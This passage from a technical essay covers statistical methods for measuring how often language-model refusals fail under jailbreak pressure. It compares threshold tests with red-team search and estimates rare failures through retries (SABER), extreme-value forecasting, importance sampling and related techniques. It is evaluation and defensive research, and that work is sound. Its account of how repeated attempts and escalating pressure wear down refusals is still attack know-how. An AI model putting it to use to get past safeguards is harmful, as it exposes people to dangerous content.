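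A search can be useful without producing a valid rate, because one confirmed failure gives the developer something to repair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and don't hold it to their conditions for comparing rates. But finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because another team may try something the first one didn't.

Estimating thresholds can reveal a large change between versions of a model that a search for a first success would miss. Suppose an update lowers the threshold in the worked example from 6 to 4 and changes nothing else. A search that goes straight to level 10 succeeds on 89% of attempts before the update and 90% after it, so it needs about 1.1 queries either way. At level 4, however, the rate at which refusals fail rises from 9% to 46%. If 10,000 users applied this level of pressure, the number who got an answer would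 rise from about 930 to 4,600.

Forty adaptive trials on each version would be enough to see this change easily. The threshold has moved by two levels, and random variation in the replies gives the difference between the two thresholds a standard error of about 0.4 levels. Using the same wordings for both versions also cancels much of the error from the choice of wordings.

In a recent system card, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to a standard set of single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The two results come from different tests, but they show why a developer can't rely on jailbreak search alone. Threshold tests could have shown whether Mythos 5.1's refusals also fail under less pressure than those of the other models.

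A search can reveal partial weakening if the tester records how many calls it took to get past the refusal for each request. If the median falls from 30 calls to 10 across 100 requests and the attack has stayed the same, the refusals have become weaker. But developers keep improving their attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with its latest attacker models, so comparing those results with the published results of an older search would mix changes in the model with changes in the attack. Testers can avoid this by running the new attack on the old model, if it is still available.

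### Letting search supply the scale

Search and threshold estimation work well in sequence. A search finds kinds of input that make refusals fail, and the tester turns them into a scale for estimating the threshold. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation similarly searches for requests that a model refuses about half the time and places them on a scale of difficulty.

The tester starts with the full record of the search, including the inputs that the model refused, because the successful input alone would mark only one level. If that input differs from the plain request in several separable ways, the tester can also undo the differences step by step to make weaker versions. The scale then runs from the plain request up to the successful input.

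Every input needs fresh trials before the tester gives it a level, because one success may have been luck. If a search tries 100 variants, each with a 5% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. That variant will still succeed only 5% of the time when retried, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the top of the scale.

As with any scale, these trials should use reference models, not the versions the tester plans to compare. Measuring 60 candidate inputs with 20 replies from each of five reference models takes 6,000 queries. This is more than a 100-request threshold test uses, but the tester has to do it only once.

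If the inputs rank in clearly different orders on different reference models, they don't belong on one scale. This may well happen with inputs found by search, since two of them can succeed for unrelated reasons. The tester should then make a separate scale for each kind of input, and apply the same changes to harmless requests to check that the model still understands them.

A scale made this way will go out of date as developers train new models on the inputs that the search found, because a new model may refuse those inputs without being any better at refusing similar ones. To check for this, the tester can keep half of the inputs at each level secret from the developer and compare the thresholds from the two halves. If the threshold rises only on the half that the developer has seen, the model has learned to refuse those particular inputs, and the tester needs to search for new ones.

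## Rare failures and repeated attempts

A halfway threshold is the level at which a refusal fails about half the time, but a failure that happens once in ten thousand tries can matter too. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one message in a thousand asked for something the model should refuse, a failure rate of one in ten thousand would mean 250 failures a day. An attacker who can retry the same request also gets many chances to make the refusal fail.

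### Reading the tail off the curve

A fitted curve gives a failure rate for every level, including low levels where the tester saw no failures. These low rates depend heavily on the formula chosen for the curve. A logistic curve and a normal curve (the running total of a bell curve) can stay within one percentage point of each other at every level. But at three of the bell curve's standard deviations below the threshold, the logistic failure rate is 0.60% and the normal one is 0.135%, about a 4.5-fold difference. At four standard deviations below, the rates are 0.11% and 0.003%, about a 35-fold difference.

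If the earlier request keeps its threshold of 6 and slope of 1.2 but has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the logistic curve gives a failure rate of about 1 in 1,300 at level 0. The matching normal curve, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 levels, gives about 1 in 85,000. A developer looking for the level where the rate reaches 1 in 10,000 would get 0.7 from the normal curve. The logistic curve has no such level on the scale, because its rate is already higher at level 0.

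Forty trials near the threshold aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Even 1,000 trials at two standard deviations below the threshold would produce about 32 failures on the logistic curve and 23 on the normal one, and each count would typically vary by about 5 by chance. Forty trials would also almost never reveal a 0.1% floor on the failure rate, but on the normal curve that floor would account for nearly all the failures at level 0.

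### What retries do to a threshold

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. The attacker therefore has an even chance when

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/N}$$

For the same request, this happens at the following levels:

| Tries | Failure rate per try | Level on the logistic curve | Level on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
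| 1 | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | Just below 0 | 1.5 |

On the logistic curve, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries without applying any pressure has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. With the 2% floor from the original worked example, that chance is 87% after only 100 tries at level 0.

This calculation works for a single request, but not for a curve pooled over many. In the earlier example of two requests whose refusals fail abruptly at levels 3 and 9, the pooled curve had a threshold of 6 and a slope of 0.55. Applied to that curve, the formula predicts that 100 tries have an even chance of producing at least one failure at level −3. But retries would change nothing, because each refusal either always holds or always fails at a given level. To predict the effect of retries, the tester needs to know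 how much failure rates vary between requests.

### When no trial fails

Testing directly at a low level avoids any assumption about the curve, but takes many trials. If a model refuses in all $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$. So 3,000 trials without a failure only show the rate is probably below 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes 3 million. Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. For a rate near 1 in 100,000, Liu and colleagues suggest about a million samples, which would contain about ten failures.

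The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the limit after 3,000 trials rises to 0.125%. False alarms are less of a problem here, because people can check the few flagged replies by hand.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts how many requests an attack will break if it can keep trying. It assumes that each request has its own success rate per attempt, $\theta$, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests broken within $N$ attempts is then

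$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the share of unbroken requests shrinks slowly. (One sentence in the paper states this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

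With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, attempts succeed 9% of the time on average. A hundred attempts per request break 74% of the requests, and 1,000 break 89%. If every request had the same 9% rate, 100 attempts would leave about 1 request in 14,000 unbroken.

The tester makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes and estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. The version of SABER that usually worked best then starts from the share of requests still unbroken after $n$ attempts:

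$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as the true one, so it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never have one. Its average error was 12.04 points. The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of attempts, as it did with TAP and Best-of-N earlier.

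Nine of SABER's twelve predictions were too low, by up to 6 percentage points, and underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error. The true attack success rates were all between 72% and 100%, so the test doesn't show how well SABER works on a model whose refusals mostly hold. The beta distribution is most doubtful for such a model, because it implies that the model will eventually comply with every request. The paper also gives a version in which the model never complies with some requests, but a small test can hardly distinguish these from requests it rarely complies with. If a model complies with a request once in a thousand attempts, it will still refuse 100 times in a row about 90% of the time.

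### Forecasting the worst queries

A rare failure can also come from an unusual query that nobody has tried yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query in a small set produces a harmful answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst case in a much larger set.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It converts each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for high scores

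$$\ln S(\psi) = c\,\psi + d$$

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. If higher scores also follow the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then $-\ln p$ has dropped by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should fail about 2% of the time.

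Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They also forecast how often queries would exceed a high probability that none or almost none of the tested queries had reached. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. Another method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. As with the logistic and normal curves, a formula that fits the bulk of the data can be badly wrong in the tail.

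Most of these tests used the model's output probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer, so they didn't count answers that gave the same information in different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query. Their predictions of whether the highest failure probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. The forecasts have no stated uncertainty, and they assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, which may not be true of a determined attacker's queries.

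### Making rare failures common

If the tester has the model's weights, another option is to sample from an altered version that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to do this, drawing replies from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and weighting each by how much less (or more) likely the original model is to produce it. The results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. If the same reduction applies at that rate, 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 direct ones, which would contain about one failure or none, so the estimate probably gives only the order of magnitude.

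Logit Path Extrapolation identifies failure-prone requests with up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling. It blends the original model with a version whose refusals have been disabled. At each token, it mixes the two models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. The tester measures the failure rate for several blends that fail often, plots the logarithm of the rate against the original model's share of the blend, and extends a straight line to a 100% share, which is the original model alone.

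The test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 replies from those it would not. Success shows that the method ranks requests well, but is weaker evidence that each estimated rate is accurate. The method also assumes that the tail follows a straight line, and it can miss failures if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

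### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel methods divide a rare event into several steps, each common enough to estimate from a few hundred samples. If a tenth of samples pass the first step, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, four steps give a rate of one in ten thousand.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and replies. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly select the most promising samples and generate new ones from them. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe replies. It then makes small changes to these prompts until it has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that brings the severity back below the cut-off, and repeats the process. For Qwen3-14B, 41% of the prompts gave extremely repetitive replies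 after three rounds of selection, so the estimated rate of such replies was $0.1^3 \times 0.41$, or about 1 in 2,400. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number would have found one or two cases.

Eshra and colleagues tested only excessive length and repetition, which come in degrees. A reply of 5,000 tokens is closer to a limit of 20,000 than a reply of 500 is. Two flat refusals can look identical even if one came much closer to failing, so RARETRAP would have no basis for choosing between them. A tester could score replies by the probability of a refusal's opening token, but this requires access to output probabilities. The choice of random prompts also changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

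Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method selects among partly written replies to a single prompt. Suppose the model starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few tokens two of them look likely to become harmful. The software copies these two until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining weight. If five of the copies end in a safety failure and no other reply does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average whichever replies the software copies, but poor choices make it less precise. The software chooses using the model's internal activity, so the tester needs access to the model's own weights.

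Most of the same team had published a related method, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in August 2026. "Twisted" methods score a partial reply by how it is likely to end, and they usually need extra training to do this well. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied them to language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tested a version that looked a few tokens ahead instead of using extra training. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, this version was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling.

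### Harmful probability beneath a refusal

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) presents bounded continuation analysis, which examines the replies a model could have given instead of a refusal. At each step, the method follows at most the two most likely tokens, to a depth of eight tokens, which gives up to 256 openings. A judge model labels each opening as harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

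Four open models refused all 100 test requests when the software always picked the most likely token. But their average probability of harmful output ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, with two Qwen models at 0.004. When Kapoor and colleagues put each request into 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest value, the Qwen models reached about 0.91, higher than Mistral at 0.78. A low failure rate without pressure is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist pressure.

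They also compared the measure with failure rates in 100 sampled replies per prompt. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, so the measure is useful for ranking prompts but doesn't replace a measured failure rate. It is also poorly suited to failures that occur once in 10,000 replies, because it discards unlikely openings and can't detect replies that turn harmful after the eighth token. If the two most likely tokens had a combined probability of 90% at every step, the openings in the tree would have a total probability of only 43%.

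### Adding the tail to a threshold test

| Method | Access needed | Possible role in a threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | Scored replies | Estimate the effect of retries at each level |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Output probabilities, or many replies per query | Estimate how often the worst wording at a level fails |
| Importance sampling and Logit Path Extrapolation | Weights of the model and an unsafe version | Estimate failure rates at low levels |
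| RARETRAP | Replies with a graded severity score | None for refusals without such a score |
| Weighted Ensemble | Weights | Estimate failure rates at low levels |
| Bounded continuation analysis | Output probabilities | Choose which requests and levels to test further |

SABER is the easiest to add. Ten attempts on each of 100 requests at 13 levels take 13,000 queries, which the tester can send all at once. Fitting SABER separately at each level estimates the share of requests on which an attacker would succeed at least once in 50 or 100 attempts. The level where this share passes one half is a threshold for an attacker with that many attempts. Nobody has tested fitting SABER level by level to find this threshold.

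For an open-weight model, the tester can first find the halfway threshold with about 40 adaptive trials. The tester can then use importance sampling or Weighted Ensemble to estimate the failure rate at two or three low levels, and include those estimates in the fit. The low end of the curve is then based on measurements as well as on the formula.

A tester who sees only replies can still tell a logistic tail from a normal one by running direct trials at one well-chosen low level. At level 1.7 in the example without a floor, 3,000 trials would produce about 18 failures if the tail is logistic and about 4 if it is normal. This takes 75 times as many queries as estimating the threshold, so the tester should reserve it for the few requests where a single answer could do the most harm.
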